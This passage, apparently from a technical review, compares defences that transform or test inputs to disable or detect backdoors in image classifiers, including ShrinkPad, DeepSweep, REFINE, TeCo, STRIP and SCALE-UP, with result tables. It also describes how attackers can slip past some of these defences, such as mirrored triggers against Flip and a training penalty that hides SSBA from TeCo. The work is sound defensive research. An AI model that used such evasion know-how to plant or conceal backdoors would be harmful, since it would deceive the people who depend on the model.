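| Blended, ResNet-34 | 93.1 / 100 | 92.8 / 0.8 | 90.4 / 50.0 | 90.9 / 18.2 | 90.7 / 6.5 | 90.6 / 1.8 |
| Label-consistent, ResNet-34 | 93.1 / 98.7 | 92.3 / 98.8 | 90.8 / 64.0 | 90.5 / 24.2 | 90.3 / 11.1 | 89.9 / 4.8 |

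At s = 1, the backdoors in ResNet-34 were much more fragile than those in VGG-19 for all three attacks, but this difference had disappeared by s = 4. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two between cells may be due to chance.

### Why one pixel of shrinking costs so much accuracy

ShrinkPad reduces clean accuracy by about the same amount at every setting from 1 to 4. Averaged over the table's six rows, ShrinkPad-1 loses 3.1 percentage points, ShrinkPad-4 loses 3.3, and the settings in between lose slightly less than either. Over the same range, the ASR falls from more than 50% to less than 5%, so a defender gains little by choosing a smaller s.

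The black border is unlikely to be the main cause. Li and colleagues used random cropping in training, so the training images already included dark edges and small shifts, but none had been shrunk by interpolation.

Bilinear interpolation blurs a picture by about the same amount whether it removes one pixel or four. When ShrinkPad-1 shrinks a picture from 32 pixels to 31, each new pixel near the left edge lines up almost exactly with an old one. The two grids shift apart by about a thirtieth of a pixel per column, so in the middle of the picture each new pixel falls halfway between two old ones. The same happens vertically, so a pixel in the centre is an equal mixture of four old pixels. Towards the right edge, the grids line up again. ShrinkPad-1 therefore blurs the centre of the picture most, which is usually where the object is.

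With s = 4, the grids go out of line and back four times across the width instead of once. The strongly blurred areas are narrower and more numerous, but the average blur is the same. If a new pixel takes a share w from one neighbour and 1 − w from the other, detail that varies independently from pixel to pixel keeps w² + (1 − w)² of its variance. Averaged over all values of w, that is two thirds in each direction, or four ninths in both together. Shrinking therefore removes a little over half of the variance in the finest detail for every s from 1 to 4. Fine detail can distinguish a cat from a dog in a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels.

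The results for Flip fit this explanation, since it moves pixels without averaging them and the loss never exceeded 0.9 points. The change in the object's size explains the results less well. An object shrinks by 3% with s = 1 and by 12.5% with s = 4, so the loss should have grown steadily if size were the problem.

Resampling is therefore the best candidate, though Li and colleagues did not isolate it in an experiment. One could test it by shifting clean pictures by up to four pixels without shrinking them, and separately blurring them without moving them. If blurring alone lowered accuracy by about three points, a defender might do better to shift the picture by whole pixels and fill the gap with black. That would still misalign a corner patch, or push part of it out of the picture, without blurring the remaining pixels.

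### The trade-off between protection and accuracy

In 2025, Chen, Shao and colleagues re-examined the choice of padding size. They planted a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the ASR and clean accuracy under ShrinkPad with different amounts of padding. Both fell as the padding increased. To see why, they plotted the network's internal features for pictures of the same class. Heavier padding changed the features of triggered pictures more, but it also shifted the centre of the clean pictures' features.

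They explain that the defender doesn't know which features belong to the backdoor and so has to alter everything. A stronger transformation therefore disrupts more of both the trigger and the object. This argument applies to input transformations in general, and they found the same pattern in a defence that hides parts of the picture and fills them in with a generative model.

Accuracy in the 2020 results is flat over a small range of shrinking, but it must eventually fall as shrinking increases. Shrinking by one pixel loses some accuracy to resampling, and shrinking by another three pixels loses little more. Much heavier shrinking removes far more of the image. At s = 16, for example, a CIFAR-10 picture keeps only a quarter of its pixels.

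ShrinkPad also did worse in the later test than in the original one. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it cut the ASR from 100% to 13.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.24% to 84.51%. That 6.7-point loss in accuracy is about twice the average that Li and colleagues found, and the remaining ASR is more than eight times as high as theirs. For the label-consistent attack with a corner patch, the ASR fell from 95.95% to 9.61% and clean accuracy from 92.12% to 85.87%.

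A difference in how the two groups calculated the ASR can't explain this. If Chen, Shao and colleagues had counted pictures that already belonged to the target class, those pictures would have added nearly 10 points to every result. But their own defence reached an ASR of 0.78% on the same attack with a clean accuracy of about 90%, so they must have left them out. The remaining differences include the network, the share of poisoned images (10% instead of 25%) and the trigger, a 3 by 3 square with a random pattern instead of a black and white one. Any of these could change how much movement and blur the backdoor tolerates, and the comparison doesn't show which one did.

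They also tested ShrinkPad on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, using larger photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and a trigger of 20 by 20. The ASR of BadNets fell from 99.55% to 2.65%, and clean accuracy fell from 65.42% to 61.44%. A defender can't keep s = 4 on pictures of this size, because the trigger would move by at most four pixels, a fifth of its width, and shrink by less than 2%. To keep the proportions of the CIFAR-10 tests, s has to be 28. The trigger then shrinks to 17.5 pixels and can land in 841 places.

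Chen, Shao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. For a model F that outputs a probability for each of K classes, they prove that

E‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ')

The left side is the average change in the model's output when T transforms the picture. On the right, μ and μ' are the distributions of the network's internal features before and after the transformation. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them, the smallest average distance the first set of features must move to match the second. α is the largest ratio of a transformed picture's probability given its original to its overall probability. They interpret the result as a limit on defences like ShrinkPad. If the transformation barely changes the features, it can't change the output much either, and a triggered picture will keep the target label.

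The inequality holds, but α is so large that the bound is far too loose to explain the measured curve. Each picture has exactly one mirror image, so for Flip on a test set of 10,000 different pictures, α is 10,000. With ten classes, the right side is about 63,000 times W₁. The left side cannot exceed √2, the largest possible distance between two lists of probabilities, so the theorem rules something out only if W₁ is less than about 0.00002. ShrinkPad gives the same α, because the 25 placements divide both probabilities by 25.

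Some transformations also reduce accuracy more than others. On CIFAR-10, Flip cut the ASR of a corner patch to about 1% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, while ShrinkPad-1 lowered accuracy by three points and left most of the attacks on VGG-19 working. The difference depends on how much the transformation changes the trigger compared with the object. Flipping an image horizontally moves a corner patch to the opposite side but leaves a deer just as easy to recognise.

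## Other transformations and why many fail

Flip and ShrinkPad both move the trigger. Li and colleagues also tested random noise and colour shifts, which leave every pixel in place, to find out whether changing only the trigger's appearance would work. These two changes failed against all three attacks.

### Noise and colour

The noise test added Gaussian noise to every pixel. With a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels out of 255, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-34 with a BadNets backdoor fell from 94.1% to 91.2%. It fell to 79.8% with a standard deviation of 10, 58.1% with 15 and 36.4% with 20. The ASR stayed at 100% throughout. At the highest noise level, the ASR was still 99.5% for Blended and 99.6% for the label-consistent attack.

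The noise is small compared with the trigger. If five of the patch's nine pixels are white, a filter with a weight of +1 on each white pixel and −1 on each black one gains 5 × 255 = 1,275 in output from the trigger. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 on each pixel changes the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 × √9 = 60, less than 5% of the trigger's contribution. Even at an opacity of 0.2, the trigger adds 255, about four times the noise. The textures that distinguish a cat from a dog are much fainter, so the noise probably hides them before it hides the trigger.

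The colour test shifted the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of each picture by a random amount. Even at the largest setting, the ASR never fell below 92.6%. But shifting the hue or saturation could not have disabled the BadNets trigger, because its black and white pixels have neither and so stay unchanged.

Changing the brightness alters the patch only a little. The largest setting multiplies every pixel by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. Black stays at 0, and white falls no lower than 153. A factor above 1 doesn't change the patch, because white is already at its maximum. Similarly, the largest contrast setting narrows the gap between black and white by at most 40%.

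These results are compatible with the earlier finding that darkening the trigger weakens the backdoor, because that experiment went as far as removing all contrast from the patch. The network seems to tolerate a moderate loss of contrast but not a severe one. The faint triggers had less contrast to lose, and the largest brightness shift slightly reduced their attack success rates, from 100% to 98.4% for Blended and from 98.7% to 92.6% for the label-consistent attack.

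Li and colleagues recommend spatial transformations because the trigger's location is tied to the backdoor's activation. But their tests show only that mild changes in appearance fail. Stronger ones can disable a backdoor without moving the trigger. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, tested a weak blur against a label-consistent attack with a small checkerboard in each corner. The blur cut the ASR from 99.5% to 0.7%, and the model classified 92.3% of the triggered pictures correctly. A weak setting of ShrinkPad left the ASR at 98.6%. Blurring averages neighbouring black and white squares into grey, which destroys the checkerboard.

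In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) found something similar with a larger BadNets patch of 6 by 6 pixels. They shrank each CIFAR-10 picture and enlarged it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. This returned everything to its original position, but the ASR still fell from 100% to 4.0%. A transformation can therefore break the trigger's alignment with the backdoor either by moving the trigger or by damaging its pattern badly enough.

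### Rotating, cropping and rearranging

Rotating a picture by an angle θ moves a point by

2r · sin(θ/2)

pixels, where r is the point's distance from the centre. The 3 by 3 corner patch in a CIFAR-10 picture is about 20.5 pixels from the centre, so a rotation of 7 degrees moves it 2.5 pixels, roughly the distance at which the ASR fell below 50% in the location experiment. At 15 degrees, the patch leaves the frame almost entirely. A patch in the centre only tilts.

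Cropping three pixels from every side and enlarging the rest would remove the entire corner patch, but a trigger further in would survive, slightly larger and slightly shifted.

Miah and Bi compared ten ways to change a picture and then undo the change, including both operations, using 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and five attacks. Halving the picture's size and enlarging it again cut the ASR most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening. This ranking is weak evidence against rotation and cropping as defences, because undoing a rotation puts the trigger back where it was, unless the frame has cut it off. The comparison therefore mostly measures damage to the trigger's appearance.

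Vision transformers divide the picture into square tiles, often 14 by 14, and label each with its position, so a defender can also drop or shuffle tiles. If a trigger fits inside one tile, dropping a random tenth of the tiles removes it only a tenth of the time. A full shuffle leaves that tile in place only once in 196 times, but it also scrambles the object. Backdoors in vision transformers may also still work when the trigger is more heavily damaged. Miah and Bi's full defence, which adds a filtering step for triggers that survive the resizing, left BadNets with an ASR of 17.5% on a vision transformer, compared with 0.3% and 0.6% on two convolutional networks.

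### DeepSweep: searching for a combination

In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) automated the choice of transformation. Their library holds 71 functions, including flips, distortions, compression, noise, colour changes and operations that drop or shuffle pixels. They tried each function on three backdoored models, with 200 clean and 200 triggered pictures per model. They discarded any function that lowered clean accuracy to 70% or below on any model, then ranked the rest by average attack success rate (ASR).

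The table shows the six best functions on two of the models. One model's trigger is a visible mark in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the other's is a watermark across whole photographs of celebrities' faces. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, as percentages.

| Function | Corner trigger | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 98.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 84.0 / 25.0 | 74.0 / 87.0 |
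| Median filter on a lightened picture | 81.5 / 28.5 | 94.0 / 82.0 |
| Median filter on a shrunken picture | 87.0 / 50.5 | 94.5 / 83.9 |
| Random shrinking and padding | 87.5 / 62.5 | 95.5 / 94.0 |
| Median filter on a smaller, high-contrast picture | 70.5 / 64.5 | 83.5 / 99.0 |
| Optical distortion | 89.0 / 99.0 | 95.5 / 89.0 |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, here 5 by 5 pixels, which tends to erase patterns that fill less than half of that window. It doesn't move the trigger, but the best of the three filters did nearly as well against the corner trigger as random shifting, rotation and scaling. No single function came close to stopping the watermark.

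Applying all six in a row disrupts more triggers but makes the pictures hard to recognise. On the corner-trigger model, this cut the ASR to 13.5% and clean accuracy to 64.5%. On the face model, accuracy fell to 40.0%, and the ASR was still 36.0%.

Qiu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model first. They apply the six functions to 10,000 clean pictures and train the model on the results for five passes, which teaches it to recognise distorted pictures and weakens the backdoor. They then try every combination of the six functions on the fine-tuned model and use the one with the lowest ASR on incoming pictures. That combination was two median filters followed by the random shift, rotation and scaling. With it, the fine-tuned corner-trigger model had 82.5% accuracy and an ASR of 8.0%, and the fine-tuned face model had 91.0% and 1.0%.

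Fine-tuning alone is not reliable. It removed the watermark backdoor completely, but a square trigger on the same face dataset kept an ASR of 100%. The fine-tuning pictures contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it. Combining fine-tuning with changes to the input reduced the square trigger's ASR to 1.5%.

Across eight attacks, DeepSweep had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5.3%, compared with 41.7% for Flip and 50.2% for ShrinkPad-4. Three of these attacks had guided DeepSweep's search for transformations, but the ASR on the other five was still between 1.5% and 4.5%. DeepSweep needs access to the model's weights and thousands of clean images, which makes it a retraining-based defence.

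All three defences averaged about 83% clean accuracy, but one very bad result lowered Flip's average: on a model trained on German road signs, it cut accuracy from 96.0% to 53.5%. This confirms that Flip suits only pictures that look much the same in a mirror. On the other seven models, Flip averaged 87.1% and DeepSweep 82.1%.

The corner trigger in the table is a more serious problem for Flip, which left its ASR at 97.5%. ShrinkPad-4 left it at 98.5%. Both defences should handle a fixed corner trigger best. Qiu and colleagues made this one with a method borrowed from adversarial examples, and their target label was the class that a clean network already assigned to the pattern. Unlike an arbitrary black and white patch, the pattern probably activates features that the network uses to recognise real deer and has learned to find in many positions.

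Comparisons that show ShrinkPad losing a lot of accuracy should be read with care. Miah and Bi report a clean accuracy of 9.1% on road signs with a BadNets backdoor, which they blame on ShrinkPad's padding. Qiu and colleagues measured 94.5% for ShrinkPad-4 on the same dataset and attack, but with a different network. A gap this large suggests that Miah and Bi used much stronger shrinking or a faulty setting.

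### Damaging the picture and rebuilding it

A stronger transformation would be less costly if the defender could repair the picture afterwards. ZIP, a method from 2023, attempts this with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. *BDFirewall* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, describes three steps:

1. Convert the picture to shades of grey.
2. Blur it by averaging neighbouring pixels.
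3. Use a pretrained diffusion model to restore the lost colour and detail.

ZIP assumes that blurring and removing colour will destroy the trigger, wherever it is in the image, and that the diffusion model won't restore it. Whether this holds seems to depend on the trigger's size. Chen, Shao and colleagues measured an ASR of 19.1% after ZIP with a 3 by 3 BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. Miah and Bi measured 100% with the 6 by 6 patch and suggest that the diffusion model reconstructs it. Blurring wipes out fine patterns but only softens the edges of a large block, so enough of the block may remain for the diffusion model to sharpen. *BDFirewall* attributes the failure to ZIP applying the same global treatment to every trigger.

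BDMAE, the defence proposed by Sun and colleagues, looks for the trigger first and rebuilds only the suspicious parts. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which can often recover the content with 75% of the picture hidden. BDMAE divides the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and works as follows:

1. Hide a random 75% of the cells, fill them in and ask the classifier for a label. Repeat with many different masks.
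2. Give each cell an image score, which is high if the rebuilt cell looks unlike the original.
3. Give each cell a label score, which is high if hiding the cell often coincides with a change of label.
4. Refine the scores over ten rounds. In each round, hide a connected group of suspicious cells. If the label changes, raise the scores of those cells and lower those of the other suspects. If it doesn't, do the reverse.
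5. Average the two scores, rebuild the cells that exceed a threshold and classify the result. If more than a quarter of the picture exceeds the lowest threshold, raise the thresholds.

This procedure assumes a local trigger that covers a small, mostly connected area and looks out of place. It worked very well on CIFAR-10, where Sun and colleagues tested several small triggers. With the larger autoencoder, the model correctly classified 92.7% of clean pictures, compared with 93.3% without a defence, and 91.1% of triggered pictures.

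BDMAE was much less accurate on harder datasets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, and the model did better on triggered pictures (73.9%) than on clean ones. This is probably because a clean picture has no trigger, so the cells whose removal changes the label are parts of the object, and BDMAE replaces details the classifier needs.

BDMAE also had trouble with a faint noise patch in the corner of pictures from a 10-class subset. The attack success rate was 14.3% with BDMAE but only 4.8% with a weak setting of ShrinkPad. BDMAE's image score is little help against a patch that hardly changes the picture. For triggers that cover the whole image, Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the picture before running BDMAE.

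*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) replaces the fixed grid with regions that follow the picture's contents. Its method, TRIM, uses a segmentation network to outline objects, parts and textures, and ignores any region larger than a quarter of the picture. It fills in the remaining regions one at a time from their surroundings, and flags each region whose replacement changes the classifier's label. It then fills in all the flagged regions at once and classifies the repaired picture.

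TRIM needs only the model's labels and makes no explicit assumption about the trigger's shape or position. But it can work only if the segmentation network separates the trigger from the rest of the picture and removing that region is enough to change the label. If a picture carries two triggers, each strong enough to produce the target label, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, and TRIM may flag neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this problem, although the ASR in their two-trigger test was only 3.5%. The ASR was highest, at 16.3%, for a trigger that varies from picture to picture.

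TRIM cut the ASR of a 3 by 3 BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 3.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.2%. With 7 by 7 patches, the ASR was 0.6% after TRIM and 39.1% after ZIP. However, clean accuracy in this test was higher with TRIM (87.2%) than with no defence (82.3%). Erasing parts of clean pictures should not improve accuracy by five points, so small differences between the defences in these tests deserve little weight.

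### REFINE: changing the meaning of the labels

The methods above all try to keep the object recognisable to the model. REFINE, by Chen, Shao and colleagues, drops that requirement. It places a trainable network, a U-Net, in front of the backdoored model to turn each picture into another of the same size. It also reassigns the model's output labels using a fixed, randomly chosen mapping in which no label keeps its own meaning. In one example, the model's output "airplane" means "cat", so the U-Net must turn every picture of a cat into something the model labels "airplane".

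The defender needs clean pictures to train the U-Net but not their labels, because the backdoored model first labels the original pictures. Training then adjusts only the U-Net until the shuffled output agrees with those labels. A second term in the training objective makes transformed pictures of the same class similar to one another. A person would not recognise anything in the transformed pictures.

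The shuffle stops the U-Net from copying its input. Without it, an exact copy would satisfy the main training goal perfectly and leave the trigger intact. When Chen, Shao and colleagues removed the shuffle, clean accuracy on the BadNets model was 91.2%, but the ASR was 70.8%. With the shuffle, the figures were 90.9% and 0.7%. The ASR also stayed above 60% without the shuffle in five of the six other attacks they tested.

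Part of this fall in ASR comes from the relabelling. Suppose the target label is "deer" and the trigger survives the U-Net. The model outputs "deer", which the shuffle converts to "frog". The attack then counts as a failure, even though the backdoor has fired and the answer is wrong. A low ASR is therefore weaker evidence for REFINE than for Flip, and the share of triggered pictures that receive their true label would be a better measure. On a BadNets model, the internal features of clean and triggered pictures from one class formed separate clusters before REFINE and mixed together after it, which is some direct evidence that the trigger disappears.

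The U-Net also seems to do much of the recognition. On a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, REFINE raised clean accuracy from 67.0% to 76.0%, although the training labels came from the original, less accurate transformer. This resembles training a second classifier that passes its answers through the first, and it needs about as much data. With a set of unlabelled pictures as large as CIFAR-10's, clean accuracy was 91.2%. It was 83.9% with 20% of that data and, in a separate test, 78.0% with 10%.

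Chen, Shao and colleagues motivate REFINE with the earlier theorem that a transformation can't change the model's outputs much without changing the overall distribution of the model's internal features. They argue that ordinary defences must preserve those features to stay accurate, and so also preserve the backdoor's effect. Shuffling the labels lets the defence change the features freely.

For Flip and ShrinkPad, the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful, and for some other transformations it is false. One example is a transformation that replaces each picture with an unrelated one from the same collection. The overall distribution of features stays the same, so W₁ is zero. The new picture doesn't depend on the old one, so α is 1. The theorem then implies that the outputs never change, but with ten equally common classes, an accurate model would change its label about 90% of the time.

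The proof takes averages incorrectly. It compares two outputs using the classes whose probabilities rise and fall the most. Those classes differ from one pair of pictures to the next, but the proof averages over the original and transformed pictures separately, as if the classes were the same for every pair.

A simpler inequality does hold for each picture:

‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖

The model converts its list of class scores, f(x), into the probabilities F(x), which can't change by more than the scores do. This supports part of the argument, since a triggered picture whose scores barely change will keep the target label.

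The limit applies to each picture separately, so a transformation can change the scores of triggered pictures a lot while barely changing those of clean pictures. The limit therefore doesn't explain why removing triggers should reduce accuracy. Accuracy falls when a transformation damages the object as much as the trigger, as heavy blurring does.

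## Detecting triggered images by comparing predictions

A defender who transforms every picture has to accept the model's answer on the transformed copy, along with any loss of accuracy. The defender can instead keep the model's answer on the original picture, C(x), and use its answer on the copy, C(T(x)), only as a check. If the two differ, the defender rejects the picture or passes it to a person.

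A backdoored model labels an image of a ship "deer" when the trigger patch is in the bottom right corner. Flipping the image horizontally moves the patch to the left side, so the backdoor fails and the model labels the flipped copy "ship". Without the patch, the model labels both versions "ship". The test compares the two labels, which takes two model runs and no knowledge of the trigger or the target label, so an API customer can use it.

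The comparison also detects an attack that defeats Flip, in which the attacker submits the mirror image of a triggered picture and Flip restores the original. The submitted picture gets the label "ship" and its flipped copy gets "deer", so the labels disagree. However, if the attacker stamps the patch in the bottom right corner and its mirror image in the bottom left, both versions carry the learned trigger in the learned place, and the labels will probably agree. The symmetrical trigger of the label-consistent attack avoids detection in the same way.

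### From one comparison to a score

One comparison gives only a yes or a no. If the transformation is random, as in ShrinkPad, the defender can repeat it k times and calculate the share of copies whose label differs from the original:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ 1[ C(Tᵢ(x)) ≠ C(x) ]

Each term in the sum is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. A picture whose label changes in 18 of 20 copies scores 0.9. If the model also returns probabilities, the defender can measure how far the probability of the original label falls. A fall from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the label unchanged but may still be suspicious.

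The defender then needs a threshold score above which to reject a picture. A defender with 1,000 clean pictures can score them all and set the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that about 1% of clean pictures will exceed it. Without clean pictures, the defender has to guess. Lowering the threshold catches more triggered pictures but also rejects more clean ones.

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of triggered pictures flagged against the share of clean pictures flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random triggered picture scores higher than a random clean one, counting ties as half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. A detector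 with a value below 0.5 tends to rank clean pictures as more suspicious than triggered ones.

### How many flagged pictures carry a trigger

The Flip results of Li and colleagues show how the basic test would perform. On ResNet-34 with a BadNets backdoor, flipping reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.8%. So the model assigned the target label to every triggered image from another class before the flip, and its prediction changed for 99.2% of them afterward.

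Clean accuracy was 94.1% without Flip and 93.6% with it, so the share of clean pictures whose predicted label changed could be anywhere from 0.5% to 12.3%. The lower bound is the difference between the two accuracies. The upper bound is the sum of the two error rates, 5.9% and 6.4%, and applies if the model got entirely different pictures wrong before and after the flip.

Suppose the test actually flags 5% of clean pictures, and one picture in a thousand carries a trigger. Among 100,000 pictures, 100 carry a trigger, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 5,094 flagged pictures, about 2%, carry a trigger.

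| Clean pictures that change label | Clean pictures flagged, per 100,000 | Share of flagged pictures with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 17% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 12.3% | 12,288 | 0.8% |

The AUROC looks nearly perfect despite this problem because it doesn't account for how rare triggered pictures are. For a yes-or-no test, it is the average of the share of triggered pictures caught and the share of clean pictures passed, here (99.2% + 95%)/2 = 0.97. For half of the flagged pictures to carry a trigger, the test could flag only 0.1% of clean pictures instead of 5%.

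Repeating the transformation doesn't necessarily help. If the model gives a blurry image of an animal almost equal scores for cat and dog, the predicted label may change in half of the copies, however many the defender makes.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM has a related problem, since repainting part of the object can change the label just as removing a trigger does. Across four attacks, they report false-positive rates of 2.9% to 6.2% for TRIM and 7.5% to 11.5% for ShrinkPad. If these are the percentages of clean pictures whose label changes, assuming 5% for Flip is not pessimistic.

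The false alarms have some use, because a clean picture whose label changes under a flip is often one that the model gets wrong. If 5% of clean pictures change label, counting shows that the model must be right on at least 91.35% of all clean pictures both before and after the flip. These pictures make up at least 96.2% of the clean pictures that pass the test, compared with an accuracy of 94.1% on all clean pictures. This may be worthwhile for a service that can send one picture in twenty to a person, but a car that has to read a road sign immediately can't use the test this way.

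### TeCo: uneven fragility

A better detector needs to look for a pattern that clean pictures rarely show. The tests of noise, colour and blur suggest one, since backdoors seem very robust to some kinds of damage and very fragile to others. A BadNets backdoor survived noise that made clean pictures hard to classify, while a weak blur nearly eliminated a label-consistent backdoor.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, built a detector called TeCo on this difference. It uses 15 standard ways of damaging a picture, each at five levels of severity. They comprise three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects such as fog and snow, and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. TeCo works as follows:

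1. Record the model's label for the original picture.
2. Apply the first kind of damage at severity 1, then 2, and so on. Write down the severity at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does.
3. Repeat this for the other 14 kinds.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the 15 numbers and flag the picture if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a triggered picture keeps its label under 12 kinds of damage but loses it at severity 1 under three kinds of blur. The numbers are twelve 6s and three 1s, with a standard deviation of 2. A clean picture might change label at severity 3 for eight kinds and severity 4 for seven, for a standard deviation of 0.5. TeCo ignores how robust a picture is overall, so a picture that never changes label and one that always changes at severity 1 both score zero.

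Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks on five datasets and four kinds of network, poisoning 10% of each training set. The average AUROC was 0.943. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, a small convolutional network, it was 0.911 for BadNets and 0.935 for Blended. The lowest AUROC was 0.682, for BadNets on a small vision transformer also trained on CIFAR-10.

Removing the three kinds of noise lowered TeCo's average AUROC from 0.945 to 0.771, while removing any other group left it above 0.92. Noise alone gave 0.780. TeCo therefore seems to need both noise, which a trigger tends to survive better than an object does, and changes that damage the trigger. Most of its 15 changes leave pixels roughly in place, so it mainly exploits a trigger's sensitivity to changes in appearance rather than position.

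TeCo still raises many false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for each attack that gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of triggered pictures caught with the share of flagged pictures that carry a trigger. At these thresholds, TeCo missed 4% of triggered pictures on average and flagged 12% of clean ones, with a range of 10% to 20% across attacks. The test set had 9,000 triggered pictures and 10,000 clean ones. If only one picture in a thousand were triggered, the same average error rates would mean that less than 1% of flagged pictures carried a trigger.

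A real defender also can't choose the best threshold, because that requires triggered pictures. With the threshold fixed at 1, TeCo correctly classified about 79% of pictures as triggered or clean on average. On convolutional networks, accuracy ranged from 92% for German road signs to 65% for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Using the mean score of 50 clean pictures as the threshold raised the average for convolutional networks to 91%.

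Both results assume that the model has a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored models to a clean road-sign model, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean pictures. They suggest that an unusually high rate of alarms on pictures known to be clean would be a sign that the model is clean. Someone who turns TeCo on without first checking for this could make a harmless model unusable.

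They suggest that the fragility is probably uneven because training makes the network rely on a simple, repetitive trigger. Some kinds of damage destroy the trigger's texture or structure and others leave it intact, while a real object has many different features the network can use. They leave a formal account to future work. The explanation fits their result for all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger changes each class to a different wrong one. The model still has to recognise the object to choose the wrong label in these attacks, and the average AUROC fell to 0.775.

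An attacker who controls the training can also try to remove the unevenness. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the model to respond to damage the same way with and without the trigger. For BadNets, this cut the AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.67 but severely weakened the attack or the model's clean accuracy. The penalty worked better for SSBA, which hides a faint pattern tailored to each picture. The AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the ASR was still 91.7% and clean accuracy dropped by only three points. The penalty failed to hide SSBA on two other datasets, where the AUROC stayed above 0.91.

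### STRIP and SCALE-UP: suspicious stability

Other detectors reverse the test and flag a picture if its label changes too little. The earliest is *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which lays other pictures over the one being tested. A trigger that works on every picture should keep working under these overlays, so the label should stay the same.

STRIP makes many copies of the input and blends a different clean picture into each. It then measures how varied the predictions are, using entropy. For a list of class probabilities pᵢ, this is

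H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one class and 3.3 when it splits the probability equally among ten. STRIP flags inputs with unusually low entropy.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They stamped a small square in the bottom right corner of 600 training pictures and labelled them all "7". When they blended a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 into a clean 8, the model's predictions varied, but when the 8 had the square, the model predicted "7" every time.

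Across three datasets, STRIP missed less than 1% of triggered pictures overall when its threshold was set to reject 1% of clean ones. That false-alarm rate is much lower than the others above, but if one picture in a thousand were triggered, only about 9% of flagged pictures would carry a trigger. STRIP also requires clean pictures to blend into each input and a model that returns probabilities.

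Later tests of STRIP gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, while Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, measured 0.989 for the same attack and dataset with a different network. *SCALE-UP* also reported 0.475, no better than guessing, for WaNet, which warps the whole picture slightly instead of adding a patch. Liu and colleagues measured 0.283 on CIFAR-10 for an attack whose trigger varies from picture to picture. Overlays evidently disrupted that trigger more than they disrupted ordinary objects.

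SCALE-UP, the detector that Guo and colleagues propose, brightens the picture instead. It builds on Li and colleagues' finding that a trigger with brighter grey pixels works as well as the original. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't brighten it alone, so SCALE-UP makes five copies of the picture, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum. It needs only the classifier's predicted labels, and flags the picture if the share of copies that keep the original label exceeds a threshold.

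On a scale from 0 to 255, multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value above 85 into 255, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 23. Most of an ordinary photograph becomes a few flat areas of white or pure colour. A black and white patch doesn't change, because black stays at 0 and white is already at 255. In a black and grey patch, the grey becomes white, which increases the contrast.

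A faint trigger should survive less well. At an opacity of 0.2 over a background of brightness 100, the patch's black pixels have a value of 80 and its white ones 131. Multiplying by 3 gives 240 and 255, and multiplying by 5 makes them all 255, so the pattern disappears. But this can't be the full explanation, because Guo and colleagues found that the model's confidence also stayed fairly stable for ISSBA, an attack that puts a different, nearly invisible trigger in each picture.

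To explain the stability, they model the network as a kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from similarity to training examples. They prove that, in this model, scaled triggered pictures keep the target label as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks are far from this limit, since poisoning about 0.15% of the training set can be enough for BadNets. The theorem therefore does little to explain why scaling works in practice.

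SCALE-UP can also raise false alarms because some classes keep their label under scaling more often than others, even without a trigger. If the defender has a few clean pictures of each class, SCALE-UP can adjust each image's score by the mean and spread of the clean pictures' scores for the predicted class.

### How one backdoor can be both fragile and stable

Detectors can flag either stable or changed predictions, depending on how they alter the image. Overlays and scaling leave the trigger in place, so it can keep the prediction stable. Flipping moves the trigger but leaves the object easy to recognise, so the prediction can change.

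| Change to the picture | Effect on a black and white corner patch | Triggered picture | Clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Moves to the other side | Label usually changes | Label usually stays |
| Overlay | Stays in place with less contrast | Label usually stays | Label often changes |
| Multiply pixel values | Stays in place unchanged | Label usually stays | Label often changes |

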